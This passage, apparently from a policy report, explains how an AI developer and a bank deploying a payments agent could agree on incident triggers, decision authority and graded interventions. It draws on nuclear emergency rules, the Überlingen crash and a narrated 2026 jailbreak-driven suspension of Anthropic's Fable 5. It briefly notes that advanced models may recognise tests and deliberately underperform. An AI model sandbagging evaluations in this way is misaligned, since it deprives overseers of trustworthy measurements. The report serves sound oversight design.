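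They could also require two alarms to go off before they stop the agent. Suppose each alarm catches 90% of faults and has a 20% false-alarm rate, and their errors are unrelated. Both would go off for 81% of faults but only 4% of the time when there is no fault, which would raise the bank's estimate of the probability of a fault to 17%. But the pair would miss 19% of faults, compared with 10% for a single alarm. Two alarms that read the same log will also tend to be wrong in the same cases, so combining the bank's payment records with the developer's data on other customers would probably work better.

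Alternatively, the companies could choose a milder action. After the weaker alarm, the bank's expected loss is about $87,000, so it would gain from any step that costs less than that and prevents the same loss. Requiring staff to approve large payments might be such a step. The developer could also pay part of the bank's cost of stopping, which would lower the bank's threshold.

During these negotiations, the bank only has to say which alarms it would act on. If it accepts the 5% alarm and refuses the 20% one, the developer can work out roughly how strong the evidence has to be, but not whether the bank is reluctant because it thinks faults are rare or because stopping would be expensive. The bank's estimate and its costs stay private, although every extra alarm it accepts or refuses narrows what they could be.

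### Ten incidents that tested escalation rules

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether the criteria in AI incident rules identify the incidents that matter. They reviewed AI laws and older rules from finance, public health and nuclear safety, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response.

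The criteria form a flowchart with three possible outcomes: "escalate", "alert" and "discard". An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls within the rules' scope. The assessor then immediately escalates a few kinds of incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt. For the rest, the assessor considers whether earlier incidents had the same root cause, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it can be reversed. A near miss can also count if it reveals a weakness that other systems share.

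The researchers tested the flowchart on ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at different times. They also varied the details to see when the outcome changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. A state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code led to immediate escalation. An exposed database belonging to Moltbook, which held 1.5 million access tokens, led only to an alert because it had done little harm so far. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, led to no action.

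Harm that built up gradually was harder to classify. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were creating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. No single image was severe enough to escalate, but assessors using the flowchart could treat them all as one incident. Even then, the incident did not reach the required severity on the numerical scale in any category of harm, so escalating it seems to have depended partly on the researchers' judgement.

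Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in existing rules, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. The bank and the developer could easily repeat each of them:

- Many rules apply only after confirmed harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The bank's trigger should go off when the agent approves a payment to an unknown account, before the money leaves.
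- Most AI rules assess incidents one at a time. DORA instead requires financial companies to combine incidents that have the same root cause. Forty wrong payments of $5,000 cost as much as one of $200,000, but the bank's staff might treat them as 40 clerical errors.
- Some legal thresholds are impossible to test in practice. A developer cannot look at its data and see an "infringement of obligations under Union law". SB 53's numbers are clear but very high, while DORA's are more practical and include effects on more than 10% of users, disruption lasting over 24 hours and losses above €100,000.
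- The rules expect an incident to have a beginning and an end, but some harm is continuous. Financial companies handle this by comparing fraud losses with a normal level and acting when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance. The bank could do the same for an agent that always gets a few payments wrong.

The study is small, and the people who designed the criteria also applied them, so the flowchart may look more reliable than it would be if others used it. The sample also includes only notable incidents, with no periods of normal operation. It can therefore show what the criteria miss, but not how often they would cause a false alarm, which determines whether the bank accepts a trigger.

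### How nuclear plants and local authorities share triggers

American nuclear plants and the authorities around them share a well-developed system of triggers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first issued guidance on these "emergency action levels" in 1979. The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) defines an action level as a "predetermined, site-specific, observable threshold" for a condition at the plant. Reaching one puts the plant into one of four emergency classes, in increasing order of severity: an unusual event, an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency.

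Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50*, as it stood in August 2026, the plant operator must agree on the initial levels with state and local authorities and get the NRC's approval. It must then review the levels with those authorities every year. The levels must be based on conditions and instruments inside the plant, such as the pressure in the containment building, as well as on radiation monitoring.

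Once the instruments show that the plant has passed a level, the operator has 15 minutes to assess, classify and declare the emergency. It must be able to notify state and local governments within another 15 minutes. The regulation forbids operators from treating the first 15 minutes as a "grace period" for fixing the problem to avoid a declaration. Without that rule, an operator might be tempted to wait, because a declaration would embarrass it, while people nearby would bear much of the risk of a delay. The bank and the developer would face a similar temptation, so their agreement should state that a trigger counts even if someone thinks the fault will be fixed in a few minutes.

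The plant classifies the emergency, but the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* explains that state and local authorities decide whether people should leave their homes. These authorities can prepare for each class in advance. For example, Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Radiological Annex* lists the plant's measures and those of the state and counties separately for each class. The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* describes this as a "graded response". An unusual event calls only for greater awareness, while an alert can bring staff into the emergency facilities as a precaution.

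A county official therefore needs to know the class and what the county has agreed to do about it, but doesn't have to understand the reactor or agree with its engineers about the chance of an accident. The bank could use a developer's warning in the same way. If the developer declared the second of three agreed classes, the bank could begin its own preparations without seeing the internal tests behind the declaration.

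A reactor differs from a rented model in important ways. The law requires nuclear operators to take part, and the NRC checks their plans. Reactor instruments also measure physical quantities such as pressure and radiation, but no instrument directly measures whether a language model has become unreliable. AI companies will therefore have to rely more on indirect signs, which will cause more false alarms.

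Nuclear plant operators start from the generic conditions and action levels in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-01* and adapt them to their own sites. The NRC endorsed the latest revision in September 2025. An AI industry body could write similar generic triggers for payments agents or medical assistants, and each developer and deployer could then adjust the numbers.

### Writing a usable trigger

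Many contracts would allow a suspension if there were "a material risk of harm", but this wording doesn't resolve a disagreement about the risk. After the weaker alarm in the example, the bank puts the chance of a fault at 4% and the developer at 19%, so both could apply the clause honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

A usable trigger specifies what to count, which records to use, what period to cover, and what count requires the companies to act. The table gives illustrative triggers for the payments agent.

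| Vague wording | Usable trigger | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| "Suspicious payments" | The agent approves three payments in an hour to accounts missing from the verified supplier list | Bank |
| "The model gets worse" | The model approves more than two of the day's 100 forged test invoices | Whichever company runs the test |
| "Problems elsewhere" | Three customers using the same version report misdirected payments within seven days | Developer |
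| "Persistent errors" | Disputed payments in a week exceed twice the average for the previous 12 weeks | Bank |

The companies should test these numbers on past data before they sign. If the bank's agent has often paid three new suppliers in an hour during busy periods, for instance, the first trigger would stop it for no good reason. The companies could raise the number or exclude suppliers that staff have just approved.

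Each trigger in the table depends on records that one company holds and the other may not see. Gomez and colleagues call a broader version of this problem "detection asymmetry". Developers often see the first signs of danger but have little incentive to report them, while the people who could judge the harm cannot see those signs. The simplest solution is for the software that keeps the count to notify both companies when the count reaches the limit. If the records are confidential, an independent auditor could confirm, without naming the customers, that three of them have reported the fault. A trigger won't work if nobody collects the data for it, so the companies need to check that each count exists before they rely on it.

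People may also try to avoid setting off a trigger. A fraudster who learns that the bank reviews payments above $10,000 can send invoices for $9,900. An employee who wants to keep the agent running can record a disputed payment as a "customer query". *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) addresses this problem for controls on AI developers' internal systems. It proposes basing the normal level of control on measurements over a recent period, which are harder to manipulate than a single cut-off, and adding preset triggers that tighten the controls immediately after a sudden change. The bank could similarly combine the 12-week average with the hourly limit.

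Mehta cites evidence that advanced models can recognise some evaluations and deliberately underperform on them. If the agent can distinguish the forged test invoices from real ones, its score may be a poor measure of how it handles real payments. The companies should therefore mix test invoices into ordinary work, make them look genuine, replace them regularly and use a separate control to ensure that none is paid.

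Acting before the evidence is conclusive can also be sensible. Karnofsky recommends a "buffer", so that safeguards apply when tests suggest a model is approaching a dangerous capability. Similarly, the bank and the developer could act after two customer reports instead of three. But this would probably produce more false alarms, and if there were too many, the bank would no longer find a stop worthwhile. A buffer therefore suits mild actions better than a full suspension.

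No list of triggers will cover everything, so the agreement needs a catch-all clause that lets a named person at either company call for action after seeing a danger the list omits. That person should describe in writing what they saw, but should not have to state a probability or reveal the company's private risk assessment.

A catch-all trigger depends on one person's judgement, so either company could misuse it to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute. It should therefore set off only a mild, temporary action, such as requiring human approval for large payments for a day. Each time someone uses it, the companies should decide whether to add a specific trigger for that kind of event.

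## Deciding who acts first

Once the bank and the developer have agreed on triggers, someone still has to confirm that one has occurred and stop the agent. If the danger falls under the catch-all clause, someone also has to judge whether it is real. The agreement could assign these decisions in four ways:

- Either company may stop the agent without asking the other.
- Both companies must agree before anyone stops it.
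- One named company, the *lead party*, decides alone.
- The lead party decides, but the other company may act if the lead has not answered within a set time.

Research on such rules comes from economics, philosophy and aviation, and applying it to AI incidents takes some adaptation.

### How often each rule is wrong

Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of choosing projects when the people who judge them make mistakes. In a "polyarchy", a project that one person rejects can still go ahead if another accepts it. In a "hierarchy", it needs approval at every level. A polyarchy accepts more projects than a hierarchy, both good and bad. Which works better depends on how common good projects are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

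Stopping an agent involves the same trade-off. Suppose the bank and the developer watch the agent separately. Each spots 80% of serious faults and wrongly suspects 5% of healthy agents, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either may stop the agent, they miss a fault only when both fail to spot it, which happens 20% × 20% = 4% of the time, so they catch 96% of faults. But a healthy agent keeps running only if neither suspects it, which happens 95% × 95% = 90.25% of the time, so they needlessly stop 9.75% of healthy agents. If both must agree, they catch 80% × 80% = 64% of faults and needlessly stop only 5% × 5% = 0.25% of healthy agents.

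Each company can use its own figures to work out what these mistakes would cost it. If either company may stop the agent, the bank expects to lose 1% × 4% × $2m = $800 to missed faults. It also expects a stop about 10.6% of the time, counting real faults and false alarms. At $200,000 a stop, that adds $21,225, for a total of $22,025.

| Rule (illustrative figures) | Faults caught | Healthy agents stopped | Bank's expected cost | Developer's expected cost |
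|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops the agent | 0% | 0% | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| Both must agree | 64% | 0.25% | $8,975 | $200,625 |
| One lead decides | 80% | 5% | $15,500 | $152,500 |
| Either may stop | 96% | 9.75% | $22,025 | $104,375 |

The bank does best if both companies must agree before the agent is stopped, while the developer does best if either company can stop it alone. The bank would rather have no way to stop the agent than let either company do so alone, because the necessary and unnecessary stops together would harm it more than the agent's faults would.

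The "either" and "both" rules give different results only when exactly one company suspects a fault. The bank estimates that a lone warning is right 3.3% of the time, well below the 10% it needs to justify a full stop. The developer thinks faults are more common, so it puts the figure at 15%, above its own threshold of 6%. Neither company is being unreasonable, and more courtesy between them would not resolve the disagreement.

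### Pausing before stopping

The companies can avoid most of this conflict by separating a brief pause from a full stop. Suppose that whoever suspects a fault may only hold outgoing payments for an hour while staff check them. If the pause costs the bank $10,000 and still averts the loss, the bank's expected cost is $1,861 when either company may pause the agent and $7,289 when both must agree. The bank then also prefers to let either company act. The developer preferred that rule even when a stop cost it $600,000, so it would still prefer it for a cheaper action.

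The bank would prefer "either" for any pause that cost it less than about $65,800. It would still prefer "either" if the pause averted only half of the loss, because its expected costs would be about $11,500 under "either" and $13,700 under "both". If the companies had to follow up every real fault with a full $200,000 stop, the costs would be about $3,800 under "either" and $8,600 under "both".

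This works only if a pause costs little, which depends on the bank's preparations. Delaying supplier payments by an hour may cost little, but an hour's delay on payday could cost far more than $65,800. The bank might therefore let either company pause the agent on most days but require agreement on payday. Alternatively, it might keep enough staff on duty on payday to approve payments by hand.

### When both companies read the same logs

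These figures hold only if the companies make unrelated mistakes. In practice they may both rely on the agent's own log, and if the log records a forged invoice as genuine, they will both miss it. The table shows how the bank's expected cost changes as their mistakes become more correlated. A correlation of 0 means the mistakes are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means the companies always reach the same judgement.

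| Bank's expected cost (illustrative) | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop, either may act | $22,025 | $18,763 | $15,500 |
| Full stop, both must agree | $8,975 | $12,238 | $15,500 |
| Brief pause, either may act | $1,861 | $3,218 | $4,575 |
| Brief pause, both must agree | $7,289 | $5,932 | $4,575 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the "either" rule catches 88% of faults instead of 96%, so three times as many get through. The "both" rule stops 2.6% of healthy agents instead of 0.25%. At a correlation of 1, every rule gives the same results as a single lead.

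The bank's preferences do not reverse, though. Lone warnings become rarer as the correlation rises, but each still has a 3.3% chance of being right, as long as missed faults and false alarms are equally correlated. If the companies shared most of their false alarms but missed different faults, a lone warning would be more likely to be right, and the bank might accept "either" even for a full stop.

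Paying two companies to read the same log is therefore poor value. The bank could instead phone suppliers to check payments while the developer compares the bank's agent with other customers' agents. They can estimate the correlation between their results by recording which of them catches each forged invoice planted to test the alarm.

### The unilateralist's curse

False stops become more common when more organisations can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Even if everyone in the group wants the best for the world,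 the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable view of publishing, who is also the most likely to have overestimated its benefits.

If the cloud host could also stop the payments agent, with the same 5% error rate, the three independent parties would together needlessly stop 14% of healthy agents. If a developer let ten customers each switch off the model for everyone, they would needlessly stop it 40% of the time. A deployer's right to act alone should therefore cover only its own use of the model.

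Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several ways to avoid the curse. People can share their evidence before anyone acts, defer to a group decision, or consider why nobody else has acted. The bank and the developer can share little evidence, for the same reasons that they keep their risk assessments private, but each can still learn from the other's not raising a warning. If the developer suspects a fault and finds that the bank does not, it should lower its estimate of the probability of a fault. That is why the estimate after a lone warning is 15%. It would have been 93% if both companies had suspected a fault.

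The unilateralist's curse also has a reverse form, in which a group acts too rarely because everyone must agree and the most reluctant party decides. If both companies had to approve a stop, either could block it, even one that had missed the fault entirely.

The curse matters less when someone can undo the action. The bank can release held payments an hour later, while the scientist cannot take the discovery back after the conference. This is another reason to let either company pause the agent but not roll it back or shut it down for weeks.

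### Giving the decision to the better informed

For a full stop, naming one company as the lead may work better than any shared rule if that company knows more than the other. Suppose the developer can detect 95% of one kind of fault, with a 2% false-alarm rate, because it sees many customers' traffic. If it decided alone, the expected cost would be $6,860 for the bank and $64,900 for the developer, both lower than under any rule in the first table.

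Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) examines when someone should hand over a decision. In his model, a principal has the right to decide, but an agent (here a person, not software) knows more about the situation and wants a slightly different outcome. If the principal asks for advice, the agent slants it to influence the decision, so the principal learns only roughly what the agent knows. If the principal hands over the decision, the agent uses everything they know but chooses the outcome they prefer. Dessein shows that handing over the decision is better for the principal than asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is small compared with the principal's uncertainty.

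For the bank and the developer, that conflict is larger than their action thresholds of 10% and 6% suggest, because they start from different estimates of the risk. The bank would want a full stop only on evidence at least 11 times as likely to appear with a fault as without one. The developer would stop the agent on very weak evidence, only 1.2 times as likely with a fault. If it could decide alone, it would stop the bank's agent far more often than the bank would want.

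Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, because the agent adjusts its proposals to get them past the veto. A better solution for the bank is to limit what the lead decides. The developer would judge only whether an agreed trigger had occurred, for example whether three customers had really reported the same fault. The two companies would already have settled how much evidence justified a stop when they chose the trigger.

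The lead can be a different company for different triggers. The bank knows most about payments to unknown accounts, while the developer knows most about trouble at other customers. The lead must also have a way to carry out its decision. If a cloud company hosts the model, the agreement could let the developer decide and require the bank to revoke the agent's credentials when the developer tells it to.

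### When the lead does not answer

If the lead catches 80% of faults when reachable, but is asleep or in a meeting one time in ten, the lead catches only 72% overall. Letting the other company step in when the lead cannot be reached restores most of the difference, minus whatever is lost during the wait.

The companies can calculate how long it is reasonable to wait for the lead. Suppose the bank's $2m loss from a serious fault would build up evenly over ten hours, at $200,000 an hour. When only the bank suspects a fault, it puts the chance at 3.3%, so each hour of waiting has an expected cost of about $6,600. Waiting can save at most one unnecessary $10,000 pause, so the bank should wait no longer than an hour and a half. If the alarm with the 5% false-alarm rate has gone off, the bank's estimate rises to 15% and the limit falls to about 20 minutes. The developer expects more harm and would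 probably want a shorter limit. Fifteen minutes, the time American nuclear operators have to declare an emergency, would suit both companies as a starting point.

The agreement also has to define what counts as a response from the lead. Only a decision from someone with the authority to make it should count. If an automatic reply or "we're looking into it" were enough, the lead could delay indefinitely. The time limit should start when the other company calls a number that someone answers day and night, not when it emails an executive. If the lead misses the deadline, the other company should be able to pause the agent but do nothing more, since it may know less about the fault than the lead does.

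### The Überlingen collision

Even two well-informed parties can cause harm if they act at the same time. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany, less than a minute from colliding, when the air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance systems issued coordinated instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed its system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

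Either plan would probably have separated the aircraft if everyone had followed it. The controller did not know what the automatic systems had advised. In its 2004 report, Germany's air accident investigation bureau blamed air traffic control's late reaction and the Russian crew's descent against the system's advice. It also found the international rules and the system's manuals incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly avoided a collision after a similar conflict in January 2001, but the rules had not changed by the time of the crash.

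In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller tells them to do something else. A controller who learns that they are doing so must not try to redirect them. The system takes precedence because it reacts within seconds and coordinates both aircraft, although the controller can see more of the surrounding traffic.

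Two companies can both stop an agent without conflict, since the second stop changes nothing. Rollbacks are more dangerous because two that make sense separately can create a combination that nobody has tested. For example, the developer might return to last month's model while the bank, unaware of this, restores last month's instructions and payment limits. If the bank had already rewritten its instructions once for that model, the restored set may have been written for an even older one. Only the lead should therefore change the model or its configuration. Until the lead says what it has done, the other company should do no more than stop the agent.

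### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, capable organisations disagreed about a danger and had not settled who would decide how to respond. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon soon found a *jailbreak*, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, also hosted its models. It could stop serving Fable 5 to its own cloud customers, but only Anthropic could withdraw it everywhere.

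Amazon told Anthropic first, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. But Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, citing Politico, reports that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, and The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* dates Jassy's discussion to Friday. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called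 officials.

On Friday officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. According to other reports, the 90-minute deadline came with the order that followed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals anywhere from using the two models without a licence. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had disabled both for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

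The parties still disagree about what happened in between. ARY News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) quotes White House adviser David Sacks as writing that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks regarded the underlying model as a cyberweapon, so he rejected the idea that such a bypass could be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, which was his fear that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might use Anthropic's models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

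Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said that other public models could produce the same results, and that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on this basis would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic complied, but said that it supported a government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, and that it did not think this was such a process.

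The two sides dispute whether Anthropic could be reached. Officials told Politico that they had initially heard Amodei was unavailable because he was at a "wellness retreat", a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first contacted Amodei around noon, that he joined the discussions about 75 minutes later, and that Anthropic had offered other executives in the meantime. If an agreement had named a duty officer, officials would not have needed to reach the chief executive.

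#### How access was restored

Anthropic's technical staff spoke to officials almost every day from 12 June and met them at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, but on Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly blocked more ordinary programming requests. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

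In exchange, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that the department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

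Deployers had no say in either decision. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that had built a legal service on Fable 5, sued the US government over the lost access, according to Thubron's *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks*.

#### Who should have decided

Later evidence suggests that the suspension was broader than the weakness required. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. It also says government testers agreed that its old and new safeguards were both extremely strong. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who was shown the report by Anthropic, told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or people it consulted, officials may have had concerns they did not share, and nobody knew the test results on the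 Friday afternoon.

None of the four rules would have settled the dispute neatly. If both sides had needed to agree, Fable 5 would have stayed online while they argued. If Anthropic had been the lead, it would also have kept the model running. The time limit on a silent lead would not have helped, because Anthropic did answer and refused. If anyone could have stopped the model, it would have been withdrawn sooner. But at least six companies raised concerns, and if six parties each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe model, at least one would do so 26% of the time.

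A pause might have helped more. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But even a short pause would have interrupted an enormous number of users over something Anthropic considered trivial, and might have encouraged officials to demand another the next time. Pausing only the affected kind of request would have been much less disruptive. The repaired Fable 5 works this way, passing blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic needed about two weeks to build and test the new filter, so a company that wants a narrow pause available within minutes has to build it beforehand.

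The sides also had no shared way to judge severity. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the government set up a standing process to reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess the danger before choosing a response. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In the early version that Anthropic published, a score calculated from four criteria sets a minimum severity, which assessors may raise but not lower. This prevents a developer from downplaying a serious finding, but it works like the "either" rule, because if several people may raise the score, the most worried of them decides. The bank and the developer could use a similar scale if raising the score led only to a pause.

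### An order of precedence for the payments agent

The table applies these rules to the bank's agent. The times are illustrative.

| Event | Lead | What the lead does | If the lead gives no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three payments in an hour to unknown accounts | Bank | Revokes the agent's payment credentials | Developer pauses the bank's access after 15 minutes |
| Three customers report misdirected payments on the same version | Developer | Suspends that version for payments, or tells the bank to stop if another company hosts it | Bank pauses its own agent after 15 minutes |
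| One company sees a danger that no trigger covers | Whichever company sees it | Requires human approval of large payments for a day | Does not apply |

The companies also need to decide which instruction prevails when two conflict. A legal order has to come first, whatever the contract says about the lead. Next in priority, a pause should stand until the lead has checked the evidence, even if the other company is sure the pause is a mistake. If the lead then decides to resume and the bank still objects, the bank should be free to keep its own agent switched off, because no developer can reasonably insist that a bank keep making payments it distrusts.

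If the developer believes that its model is dangerous while the bank is the lead, it should be able to refuse the bank's requests for a short time, but only after warning the bank so that staff can take over. Without that warning, the bank might mistake the refusal for a technical failure and switch the agent to another supplier's model, which could approve the same forged invoices.

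## Setting how far an intervention goes and when it ends

The lead party could respond to a trigger with anything from slowing the agent down to shutting off the model for every customer. If the companies agree only that the lead may "intervene", the bank doesn't know what it has consented to. They therefore need a list of permitted actions, from mild to severe, with a time limit on each and conditions for returning the agent to normal operation.

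### What a developer can do short of a shutdown

The most thorough list of developers' options dates from about six months after the release of GPT-4. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described 20 ways to restrict a model that is already in use. They fall into five groups:

- **Users:** block particular people or organisations, or admit only those on an approved list (an "allowlist").
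- **Frequency:** cap the number of prompts, users, applications or calls to other software.
- **Capabilities:** filter the model's outputs, shorten the text it can handle at once or limit how far it can act alone.
- **Uses:** forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown:** withdraw the model, power off its servers, destroy it, or keep it offline until an independent review approves its return.

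Rollback has no entry of its own, but the paper suggests moving most customers to an older model while those with safety-critical services keep the current one.

An allowlist, which lets trusted customers keep using a model when others are cut off, helps when outsiders are misusing the model but not when the model itself is at fault. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users when customers mark more than 3% of a model's answers as unsatisfactory. Those users keep getting wrong answers, so staff have to shut the model down completely. Similarly, if a bank's agent is misreading invoices, keeping the bank on the allowlist would only let the errors continue.

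Developers have since adopted many of these measures. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations, and its repaired Fable 5 filters some requests and passes them to an older model. A dozen companies have published thresholds for acting on dangerous capabilities, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted developers to share safety information through the then newly formed Frontier Model Forum. The Forum described its information-sharing work at NIST's workshop in May 2026.

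Their advice that developers keep control over access has had less success, since cloud companies run many models and some developers publish their weights. They also advised developers to write these actions, and fallbacks for affected customers, into contracts. Hosts such as AWS reserve the right to suspend a customer, but no published contract appears to combine graded actions with agreed fallbacks. There is also no industry-wide standard. MeriTalk reports that NIST is still considering whether its revised incident guidance should have a separate part on misuse and malfunctions.

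### Grading actions by the damage they do

An intervention can cause more damage than the problem it was meant to stop. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, from the NIST workshop, Saul (2026) warns that stopping an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it, and that rolling back a model can break services built for the newer version. He recommends drawing up a decision tree for each AI component beforehand. It should record what the component does for the business, the ways to contain it, the losses each would cause, and who has the authority to accept them. At the bank, an engineer might be allowed to disconnect a tool, while only the head of payments could approve a full stop on payday.

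The plan also has to work before anyone understands the fault. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation from the technology investor In-Q-Tel, Brennen (2026) says that finding the cause can take weeks. Before deployment, every AI system therefore needs a "short-term containment plan" that describes what to do with the system in the meantime. In an analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% involved no attacker. The sample predates today's agents, but the finding is a reason to plan for malfunctions as well as attacks.

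The tables apply this approach to the payments agent and assume that the bank uses the developer's own API. No published guidance sets time limits for these actions, so the limits, like the other figures, are illustrative.

| Developer's action | Takes effect | Reversing it | Who else it affects | Harm to the bank | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's request rate | Minutes | Immediate | Nobody | Invoices wait longer | 3 days |
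| Restrict a feature or tool | Minutes if the control exists, weeks if not | Immediate | Other customers, unless the control is specific to the bank | Some legitimate payments fail | 7 days |
| Block the agent's access | Minutes | Immediate, once the bank has sorted out unfinished work | The bank's other services, if they share an account | Staff have to take over | 24 hours |
| Roll back the model | About a day | About a day | Every customer on that version | The bank's instructions may not suit the older model | 14 days |
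| Suspend the model for everyone | Hours | Hours, though some customers may have left | Every customer | Staff have to take over, perhaps for weeks | 48 hours |

| Bank's action | Takes effect | Reversing it | Who else it affects | Harm it causes | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require human approval | Minutes, if staff are on duty | Immediate | Suppliers | Slower payments | 7 days, or 1 day under the catch-all clause |
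| Disconnect a tool, such as the one that edits supplier records | Minutes | Immediate | Other software that uses the tool | Half-finished changes | 3 days |
| Revoke payment credentials | Minutes, but open sessions may last longer | An hour or more | Other software that shares the credentials | The agent cannot pay anyone | 24 hours |
| Switch to the fallback | About an hour | Hours | Departments that lend staff | Slower payments and some human error | 21 days |
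| Stop payments with no fallback | Minutes | Hours, to clear the backlog | Suppliers, and employees on payday | $10,000 an hour | 20 working hours |

Blocking a single account has little effect on a developer with thousands of customers, but it cuts the bank off completely. The companies should therefore grade each action by how much it harms the company it hurts more.

They don't have to try the actions in order. Suppose a faulty agent is losing $200,000 an hour, as in the earlier example. Slowing the agent to a quarter of its normal speed would reduce the loss to $50,000 an hour, so the bank would lose $2m in 40 hours instead of ten. Requiring human approval could prevent most of the loss while delaying suppliers about as much. A rate limit is therefore most useful at night, when nobody is available to approve payments.

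Software can take some of the milder actions by itself. In September 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a framework for estimating the risk of defensive actions and automating the least risky first. These often involve advising a person instead of changing a system directly, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. The NCSC's Dave Chismon cautioned that proving an action is low-risk needs more research. The bank could let software hold any payment to an unknown account, but have a person decide whether to stop all payments.

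Someone has to consent again before an intervention can continue past its time limit. For the bank's own actions, a senior manager at the bank decides, and the developer has no say. If the developer has restricted only the bank, it needs the bank's agreement to continue. If it has suspended the whole model, it cannot give every customer a veto, so its senior management should decide again and explain the decision to customers. If nobody renews an action, the agent should return to working under human approval, never to full service. Otherwise, a faulty agent could regain control of payments because nobody answered an email over a weekend.

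### Stopping the agent does not recall its payments

When the bank's agent approves an invoice, it sends an instruction to the payment system, which queues the instruction and then passes it to a payment network. Switching off the model prevents further instructions but doesn't stop those already queued or sent to the network. In the euro area, an instant payment has to reach the recipient within ten seconds, after which the bank can only ask for the money back.

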